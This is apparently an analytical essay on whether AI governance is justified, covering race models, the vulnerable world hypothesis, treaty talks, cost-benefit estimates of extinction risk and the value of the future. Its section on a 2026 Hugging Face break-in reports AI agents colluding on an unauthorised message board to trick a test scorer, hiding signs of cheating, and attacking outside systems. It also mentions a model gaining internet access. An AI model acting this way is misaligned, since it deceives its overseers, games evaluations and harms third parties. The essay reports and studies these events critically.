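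Not all of these results hold in other models. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, players compete by pushing a dangerous activity towards an unknown threshold beyond which nobody survives. The danger arises only when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes each of them less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause firms to deploy AI too early, but can also cause them to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments.

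*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, whereas in nuclear deterrence the prospect of a worse disaster is supposed to make each side more careful.

In most of the models, rivals left alone can take more risk than they would choose together. This is a good reason to think that some common rules could lower the danger, which is the second premise of the argument for governance. It is much weaker support for the first premise, that the danger is substantial. Rivals would have the same incentives if the true risk were one in a million, and the probability of doom in the models depends on what the economists assume.

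### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a broader reason to expect trouble from technology of every kind. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it can't un-invent a technology.

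The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, especially when national security is involved.
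3. People and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts more than ten years. A depression that severe would qualify but isn't a catastrophe in the sense used here, so the hypothesis could be true even if the probability of catastrophe is low.

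| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's imagined example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear power can strike first without fear of retaliation |
| Type 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Global warming is several times worse than it really is |
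| Type 0 | People go ahead with something they think is safe, and it isn't | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

The AI race most resembles Type 2a, even if nobody wants a disaster. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler might not. In reality, the scientists correctly ruled out the danger before the first test in 1945. Nine years later, physicists expected about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test and got 15. Bostrom considers it lucky that they got this calculation wrong rather than the one about the atmosphere.

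Governance helps more with some of these types than others. An agreement between rivals can remove the incentives behind Type 2a, but it does much less about Type 0, where even well-coordinated people would go ahead because they are mistaken about the danger. For someone who mainly fears that everybody, including regulators, will wrongly believe a superintelligence is safe, the main benefit of an agreement is that it gives scientists time to find the mistake.

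Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable, and has little hope for two of them. He thinks stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, although slowing the most dangerous technologies relative to protective ones could help. Changing people's motives would also help too little, since a single person might be enough to cause some disasters. The other two ways would fill gaps in governance. States would need extremely effective preventive policing at home, which he illustrates with a scenario of constant surveillance, and a way to cooperate reliably with each other even when they have strong incentives to cheat.

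He does not show that the world should close these gaps. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody can reasonably be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger policing and global governance, and he leaves the overall judgment to others.

### Building governance before the danger is plain

Bostrom also argues that in some scenarios the protective system would have to exist before anyone invents the dangerous technology, because afterwards it might be too late to build one. He wants states to use periods of relative peace to strengthen their means of resolving disputes. If an institution takes ten years to build and the clear warning comes three years before the disaster, a government that waits for the warning will finish building it seven years after the disaster.

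The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human approval, suggest how long it can take to build governance. Countries began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014 under a convention that requires consensus. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that India, Israel, Russia and the United States repeatedly used that requirement to block negotiations on a binding treaty. The thirteenth year of talks ended on November 21, 2026, with an agreement to start drafting an instrument. Experts now have two years to produce it, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they will also recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

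The talks support Bostrom's claim that governance takes a long time, but give less support to the idea that starting early solves the problem. Diplomats started early, yet the weapons came before an agreement. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that, according to activists, some armed drones can already strike targets independently and have done so in a few conflicts. The main obstacle seems to have been that several of the most powerful states wanted the weapons. If the same states had met under the same rule ten years earlier, the extra time might only have prolonged their disagreement.

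A treaty on superintelligence could be easier to agree on than one on autonomous weapons, which mainly threaten the enemy, if governments accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that building superintelligence would be suicide. States could also choose a forum where no single country has a veto, as some observers now recommend for autonomous weapons. But a treaty would achieve little without the countries that have the most advanced AI, and those countries would be giving up the most.

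### The break-in at Hugging Face

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two outside groups investigate: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), summarises their findings.

Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Judging by the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some also tried to hide signs of cheating in their records, though they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

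This was a failure of the baseline, in which companies police themselves. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid such an embarrassment, but it says that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after July 13. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

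The outside scrutiny was also limited. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, but not whether the company's safeguards worked or its planned repairs were adequate. The investigators thanked OpenAI for setting an excellent precedent, which it probably did.

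The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. It shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale without instructions and that a leading company can fail to contain them, and most accounts of losing control to AI depend on both. But those accounts also require AI that has a goal incompatible with human survival and can achieve it against determined opposition, whereas the July agents were trying to get a better test score.

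How much the break-in should change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on what they expected beforehand. Someone who starts at 5% and thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't should move to about 9.5%. The estimate shouldn't change at all for someone who thinks any powerful new software would have gone wrong this way in either world.

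### The pace of progress at Anthropic

On November 5, after 11 weeks with internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI. People still directed the research, mostly using AI as an assistant.

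METR cautioned that its measure may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It saw no major bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. As a result, the public can't check much of the assessment.

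Even so, the finding makes the timing problem worse. If other developers speed up in the same way, as much technical progress will happen during two years of drafting a treaty as used to happen in four, and drafting has not become twice as fast to match.

It also makes the race models look more realistic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that on September 12, while METR was still examining the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If Anthropic wants everyone to slow down but keeps accelerating until they do, it is behaving roughly as Bueno de Mesquita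 and colleagues would predict. The call may also have been insincere, but either way it had not slowed Anthropic down by the end of October.

Like the break-in, METR's findings fall far short of showing that AI is likely to cause extinction. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that AI may be improving itself without human help in less than a year and that this would be likely to kill everyone. METR didn't measure either of those things. Faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems, but it isn't evidence of how hard they are.

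### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against the first premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the world profoundly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people will remain in control.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Invention can be quick, but the other two steps are slow. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electricity, because they had to redesign their factories around it. Hospitals, banks and armies are slower still when mistakes are dangerous, and a business will usually discover that a system is unreliable while the stakes are low, before handing it important decisions. On this view, an AI system would need a long record of good behaviour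 before anyone gave it enough authority to cause a catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that writers on superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. A system that reasons brilliantly still needs money, access and permission to change anything, and people can limit all three. Engineers have many ordinary ways to control systems they don't fully trust, such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. People who use AI also become more capable, so a future AI wouldn't face the unaided humans of today.

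They therefore want resilience, meaning a society that can limit damage and recover from it. They suggest measures such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the defences that attackers would have to get past. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations because the restrictions would be hard to enforce and, if they did work, a mistake by one of the few developers left could affect everyone. They also don't think anyone has a sound method for estimating the probability of extinction, so they prefer policies that are useful whether or not the pessimists are right.

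This is a strong argument, and much of what happened in 2026 fits it. The agents in July did limited damage, outsiders learned from it, and companies changed some of their practices, which is roughly how resilience is supposed to work.

The year's events fit less well with their assumption that danger arrives slowly, as AI is adopted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly running on an internal model, so cautious organizations such as hospitals and banks had no say in whether to trust them. AI companies also adopt their own inventions at once, because the obstacles that slow AI's spread through the economy barely exist inside them. METR's finding suggests that AI is speeding things up most inside these companies.

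The deeper disagreement is about whether society would survive its first serious failure. Resilience works well for harms that people can learn from, but it doesn't help against one that kills everybody or permanently takes away their control. Narayanan and Kapoor think many layers of defence would have to fail before that happened. Barnett and Scher think a sufficiently capable AI could get through all of them. The evidence so far comes from systems too weak to test either view.

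People who accept the normal-technology view can still support governance. A legal duty to report incidents, enforced by an agency, counts as governance under the earlier definition. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt that catastrophe is likely enough to justify the more restrictive kinds.

### A friendly world

Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's idea the friendly world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world remains as loosely governed as it is now. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a scale with many positions in between.

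The obvious evidence for a friendly world is that people have invented an enormous number of things and civilisation is still here, richer and healthier than ever. This deserves some weight, but we have to discount it because nobody would be around to examine the record if a technology had destroyed civilisation. Nielsen adds that past experience comes mostly from undirected exploration, whereas scientists who understand a subject can deliberately search for its most dangerous possibilities. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

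Nielsen also imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Ordinary fires can't burn there, so nothing its inhabitants had experienced would suggest that they were in danger. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set most of the surface alight.

He doesn't claim that we live on such a planet. He assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, and he now takes the alternative seriously enough to doubt that people should always pursue all basic science openly. But he wants any replacement for that principle to keep most of the benefits of science and liberal institutions. A person can share his uncertainty and still think the risk from AI is very low, because a black ball, if one exists, might not be AI.

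### Liability, insurance and self-interest

Even if AI is dangerous, courts, insurers and the companies' own interest in staying in business could plausibly deal with common accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often part of a product's quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident. Insurers help when they charge careless customers more. But the paper argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes, citing rushed tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence.

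Liability is poor at deterring the largest harms, for the reason in the first example above. The $1 trillion company already stood to lose everything in a disaster, so the prospect of a court order to pay $500 trillion afterwards wouldn't change its decision, and if everyone were dead there would be no court to issue one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential, if the law is designed correctly. The law has to affect the company before the disaster, perhaps by making it buy insurance or set money aside before it releases a model. This may well be the right policy, but it is a form of governance, since it would require a law, inspectors and a way to stop companies that refused.

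Self-interest is a similarly limited safeguard. Executives have a powerful reason not to be reckless, because they and their families would die in an extinction too. But the firms in the table above also counted their own destruction as a loss, and they stayed in the race because leaving would not have prevented it.

A company that wants to be careful also has to judge its own risks correctly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR said that the company's August report had understated how fast its progress was accelerating. Anthropic had invited the reviewers and their criticism, which a company that cared only about appearances would not do, but its reports still erred in the direction more comfortable for the company.

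OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is the best recent evidence for self-regulation. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. When it resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet. No law required these steps, and the pause was expensive because it left researchers and computers idle.

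A sceptic would reply that the pause lasted eleven days and came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when another escape could have harmed OpenAI far more than the delay. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to start again. Such a short pause shows little about whether the company would stop for a year if it found a problem it couldn't fix and a rival was about to overtake it.

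## How much is gained by lowering the risk

Governance passes the test set out earlier when (p0 − p1) × S is larger than its costs, where S is the value lost in a catastrophe. People disagree about S even more than about p0. S is very large even if we count only people alive today, and it can be more than a trillion times larger if we count everybody who might ever live. Much of the writing on existential risk relies on the larger number, but the general claim may not depend on it.

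### Counting only people alive today

US government agencies set a dollar value on safety by estimating what people pay to avoid small risks, for instance from the extra wages workers earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life.

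The United States has about 330 million people. A measure that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million prevents 330 American deaths in expectation. If each death prevented is valued at $10 million, the measure is worth $3.3 billion. A cut of one percentage point is worth 10,000 times as much, or $33 trillion, which is more than the country produces in a year. These figures exclude people in other countries and future generations.

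It also implies that S is $3.3 quadrillion for Americans alone. We shouldn't take this figure too literally, because the price is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, and a person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. The method also counts only deaths, so the estimated loss would be zero if humanity permanently lost control of its future but everyone stayed alive.

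In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Drawing mostly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the risk at 17% per century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. By this estimate, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

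Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade and assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is at least five-ninths of the world's population. Applying that share to the US population, they estimate that the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, measured in years of life, goes to Americans who are already alive.

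The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as a low bar that the package plausibly clears. They have some room for error, since the package would break even at about 0.06 points. A more serious limitation for judging AI governance is that at most $10 billion of the money goes to AI safety and governance, while most of the rest goes to biosecurity. The calculation is a good argument for cheap measures against AI risk, but it doesn't cover anything as expensive as a halt.

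Cooperation between countries makes more measures worthwhile. A $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail a cost-benefit test for the United States alone, but it could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost, because all of their citizens would benefit. This favours treaties over national action, if the other countries pay.

### How much to spend on AI safety

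In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks the question about AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans and led them to give up about 4% of a year's GDP. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade.

In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives in ten years. In the main case, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes half of the removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left of that part, and so on. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations.

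The person should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. In the main case, that means spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, this is over $4 trillion a year.

| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
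| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Because nobody knows the right values for the model's inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them. In the main case, the first dollar spent buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar buys about 30 cents' worth, so it isn't worth spending.

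So the model doesn't show that every possible risk of extinction justifies spending. The answer depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, which is a guess because nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety. The model also assumes that people will build AI, so its results apply more to funding research and inspection than to a treaty that stops development, whose main drawback is doing without the technology.

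Still, 1% is lower than most of the expert estimates given earlier, and the recommended spending is very large. If those estimates are roughly right, S is large enough even without counting future generations, and the harder question is whether governance can lower the risk.

### The argument from a vast future

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people that could be. The Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If humanity settled it and 10 billion people lived around each star, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Each second of delay in settling it would then prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

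Bostrom concludes from this that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should follow the rule "Minimize existential risk!" rather than develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can only speed up or slow down technological development by years or decades. Suppose the settled galaxies would support people for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that future, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk would lose the same amount in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt to AI is worth it if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than one in 100 million.

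The argument needs several assumptions:

1. Future lives count even if those people will never exist unless we act (the impersonal view).
2. Those lives would be good on average, which some people dispute.
3. Value adds up, so that a trillion good lives are worth far more than a billion.
4. A good life matters about as much in a million years as it does now.
5. If humanity avoids this catastrophe, it has a reasonable chance of surviving for a very long time.

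The fourth assumption matters because discounting the future at a constant rate of even 1% a year would overturn Bostrom's conclusion, although he thinks it survives some discounting. A one-year delay would then lose about 1% of the future's value, so lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year, instead of 10 million. Many philosophers would reject this discounting because they think a person's date of birth shouldn't affect how much their life matters.

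S is much smaller for anyone who rejects the impersonal view. On a person-affecting view, Bostrom says, extinction is bad because each living person would lose an average of perhaps 40 years of life. Preventing it is then very important, but comparable in importance to fighting poverty and disease. Someone with this view also has a reason to want technology to advance quickly, since it might save people who would otherwise die of old age.

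Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds that appealing to the vast future would justify too much. If S is practically unlimited, a government should impose extreme hardship on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, so that someone would be left to rebuild civilisation. Citizens would vote that government out, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be entitled to do so.

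They also argue that ignoring the far future would make little difference to policy, because the measures that reduce extinction risk most per dollar already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Further measures would reduce the risk by less because they overlap with these. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either probability removes half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. The argument is plausible for safety research and disease monitoring. It is less clearly so for a long halt to AI, which might lower the risk a great deal and still not be worthwhile for people who consider only their own interests.

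### Why a high risk can make the future less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the fifth assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and a later version, *High risk, low reward*. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count and that value adds up, then shows that people who think extinction is likely have less reason to expect a vast future.

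In his simplest model, which comes from Ord, every century that humanity survives has the same value v. Each century also carries the same probability r of extinction, after which there is no more value. Call the expected value of the future V. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces a future exactly like the one it faces now, which is worth V again. Therefore

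V = (1 − r) × (v + V)

Solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, V is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose governance removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The probability of extinction this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by f × r. Survival is worth v + V, which works out at v/r. The gain is therefore

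f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain from lowering the risk r by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high r is. A higher risk gives governance more to remove, but it also shortens the future that would be saved, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk gains half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it entirely gains only one century.

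If we measure the reduction in percentage points, each point gains less the more pessimistic we are about the risk. Lowering a 2% risk by one point halves it and gains half a century, whereas lowering a 20% risk by one point gains a twentieth of a century.

A lasting institution would do better because it could also lower the risk in later centuries. With r at 20%, the gains are as follows.

| What governance achieves | Gain in centuries |
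| --- | --- |
| Removes half of this century's risk | 0.5 |
| Removes all of this century's risk | 1 |
| Removes all risk for three centuries | 3 |
| Removes a tenth of the risk in every century | 0.56 |
| Removes half of the risk in every century | 5 |
| Removes nine-tenths of the risk in every century | 45 |

Forty-five centuries is a long time, but far shorter than a billion years. The gain is somewhat larger if later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. Suppose value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in every direction. If the risk is 20% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains about 60 times the value of the present century. If the risk is 2% per century, the same cut gains more than 73,000 times the value of the present century, so a higher estimate of the risk still means a smaller gain.

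The mathematics is correct, and people often make the mistake of multiplying a high risk by a vast future without noticing that a high risk makes a vast future unlikely. But a constant risk of 20% per century is a strong assumption. It would give humanity only about an 11% chance of lasting another thousand years, yet our species has already survived some 3,000 centuries. The risk must have been far lower for most of that time, so it has changed before and could change again.

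### The time of perils

The usual reply is that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils. On this view, the risk is high now because technology has advanced faster than people's ability to manage it, but it will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% per century after that. Humanity has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance of surviving to the low-risk period. Removing a tenth of this century's risk lowers it to 18% and raises that chance to 0.82 × 0.8 = 65.6%. Reaching the low-risk period is worth 999 centuries, so the extra 1.6 percentage points are worth about 16 centuries. In the constant-risk model, the same cut was worth a tenth of a century.

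The next table, from *High risk, low reward*, shows how the value of that cut depends on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterward.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasted two centuries and the risk then fell to one in a million, the gain would be about 16,000 centuries. The value is again very large, but only if the danger is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. In Thorstad's analogy, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend should spend a great deal on staying alive until Monday, but someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway and should probably enjoy the time left.

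Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Some people expect humanity to become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. If the governments of the United States, India and China acted for everyone, the number of people they care about would grow by a factor of at most about 25, because the United States already contains about 4% of the world's population and India and China more than 15% each. That is far short of what the argument needs. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 per century, and a few colonists on Mars could do little to stop an AI that had taken over Earth.

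Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people grow richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the greatest risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each has a strong incentive to let the others pay for it.

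Thorstad leaves the most relevant argument to a footnote. Many people expect AI itself to end the time of perils, since a well-behaved superintelligence could guard against every other danger. In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of the paper (2023), Larks complained that this is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Wei Dai argued there that once people have invented nearly everything possible, no new technology can surprise them, and they could build defences against every known danger. Risk would then stay high only if some danger had no affordable defence, and he put the chance of that at about 20%.

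These objections are reasonable, because most of the danger from AI may come from a single step, building the first superintelligence. Nuclear weapons are a risk for as long as they exist, whereas much of the danger from AI could pass once that step had been completed safely. Later systems could still escape control, unless the first one prevented it.

Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists 18 premises that the AI version of the argument may need, including that a well-behaved AI could permanently solve all the other risks. He thinks it reasonable to consider it unlikely that all 18 are true, but even a small probability may be enough. A 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million still makes lowering the risk worth about 160 centuries. Bernard warns that anyone who relies on this must be comfortable letting improbable scenarios drive their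 decisions. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, replies by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

### Governance that ends the danger

Thorstad and his critics mostly ask whether something else will lower the risk, but lasting governance could itself lower it. Suppose the risk is again a constant 20% per century, and an institution leaves this century's risk unchanged but has a 1% chance of lowering the risk to 0.1% in every later century. If it succeeds and humanity survives this century, the future after this century is worth 999 centuries instead of 4. The expected gain is 0.8 × 1% × 995, or about 8 centuries, which is eight times the gain from removing all of this century's risk.

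By this measure, an inspectorate that teaches states how to control dangerous technology together could be worth much more than an emergency ban that prevents one disaster and then collapses. But the estimate depends on the safety lasting. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would survive for about 100,000 years on average. *High risk, low reward* asks whether anyone can seriously expect an institution founded today, or its descendants, to last for millions of years. It might only need to last until people developed better protections. But an institution that could keep the risk down for so long would also be very hard to remove if it became oppressive.

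### What each view implies for the general claim

For someone who counts only people alive today, the economic cost of governance can outweigh the reduction in risk. At $10 million per life, an American's life is worth about 118 years of GDP per person. Ignoring discounting and any risk of tyranny, governance that costs 1% of GDP for ten years breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by about 0.085 percentage points. A halt that costs 10% of GDP for ten years has to lower it by about 0.85 points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should therefore reject the halt even if it would work perfectly, but could still accept the cheaper governance. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the halt if it removes at least a tenth of that risk.

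Thorstad's constant-risk model gives future people some weight but makes S only v/r, or five centuries at a risk of 20%. Governance that removes a fifth of this century's risk then gains twenty years of human existence, which would justify a good deal of expense. *High risk, low reward* itself accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today. The model is a strong objection to the idea that any reduction in risk, however small, justifies any sacrifice, but a weak objection to the claim that building such governance is good in expectation.

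If the future is vast and the danger will pass, S becomes so large that money hardly matters. But a permanent tyranny would spoil that same future, so T grows along with S. In the earlier example, governance was worth having if it added less than 3.75% to the probability of tyranny. If the losses from catastrophe and tyranny were both a trillion times larger, the ordinary cost of governance would be negligible, but the limit would rise only to 5%. Someone who supports governance because the future is vast can therefore ignore nearly all of its ordinary cost, but not the chance that it creates a regime that lasts as long as the future does.

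## Whether the future saved would be good

The value lost in a catastrophe, S, is the value of a future in which humans stay in control minus the value of whatever follows the catastrophe. The estimates of S above assumed that the human future would be good and that a catastrophe would leave almost nothing worth having. If the human future would be bad enough, or the alternative good enough, S is zero or negative, and even free and perfectly effective governance isn't worth having.

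### The suffering-focused argument

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views on which preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Milder versions might count pain as ten times as important as the same amount of pleasure. On stronger versions, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

One argument for the stronger versions starts from what adding up welfare implies. Suppose one world contains a billion people with wonderful lives, worth 100 units each. Another contains 10 billion people whose lives are nothing but agony, worth −100 each, and 2 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, worth 1 each. The first world adds up to 100 billion units and the second to 1 trillion, so anyone who ranks worlds by total welfare has to prefer the second. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. We can avoid it by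 denying that happiness can outweigh agony, but not by giving suffering ten times the weight, because adding enough barely good lives would make the second world's total higher again.

On that view, a future with trillions of happy people isn't worth having if billions of others are in torment. The usual reason to expect torment on that scale is the record so far. Someone who predicted in 1921 that moral progress would stop human-caused suffering from growing would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to spread across the world. Digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) could be the next case. They would be easy to copy and useful to mistreat, and they would be even stranger to us than animals are. Conflict between powerful groups could also create suffering, if some of them threatened to torture beings that others cared about.

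It may also be easier to make a very bad world than a very good one. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compares a world of intense, mindless pleasure, which seems good but not very good, with a world of intense physical pain, which seems far worse than nothing. If a very good future requires freedom, knowledge, love and much else at once, while a terrible one requires only pain, a future that nobody steers carefully could easily be bad overall.

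The stronger versions have consequences that many people find just as hard to accept. If nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, one case of torture per century would make a painless end to all life better than an otherwise perfect future. Defenders reply that we should distrust our horror at this, since evolution would have given us a liking for existence whether or not existence was good. This is a fair point, but it explains away only one of the relevant intuitions. Someone unsure which view is right should probably give extra weight to suffering without letting it settle every question.

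### Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for survival

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) tried to work out whether preventing human extinction does more good than harm, counting everyone who might live over the next billions of years. They assume that those lives matter and that we should aim for what we would want after careful reflection. They also count an extra happy life as good and an extra miserable one as bad, which the stronger suffering-focused views reject.

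They give little weight to extrapolating from the present, but the present does offer some reason for hope. Most people say they are satisfied with their lives, and factory farming may end as moral concern spreads to animals.

More of their case rests on what future people will want. Later generations should know more and have more time for moral philosophy, and people try to help others far more often than they try to hurt them for its own sake. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. But most suffering is a by-product of other aims. Hens on factory farms suffer because farmers want to produce cheap eggs, not because farmers want them to suffer. A high ratio of altruism to malice is therefore weak evidence about how much suffering indifference will cause.

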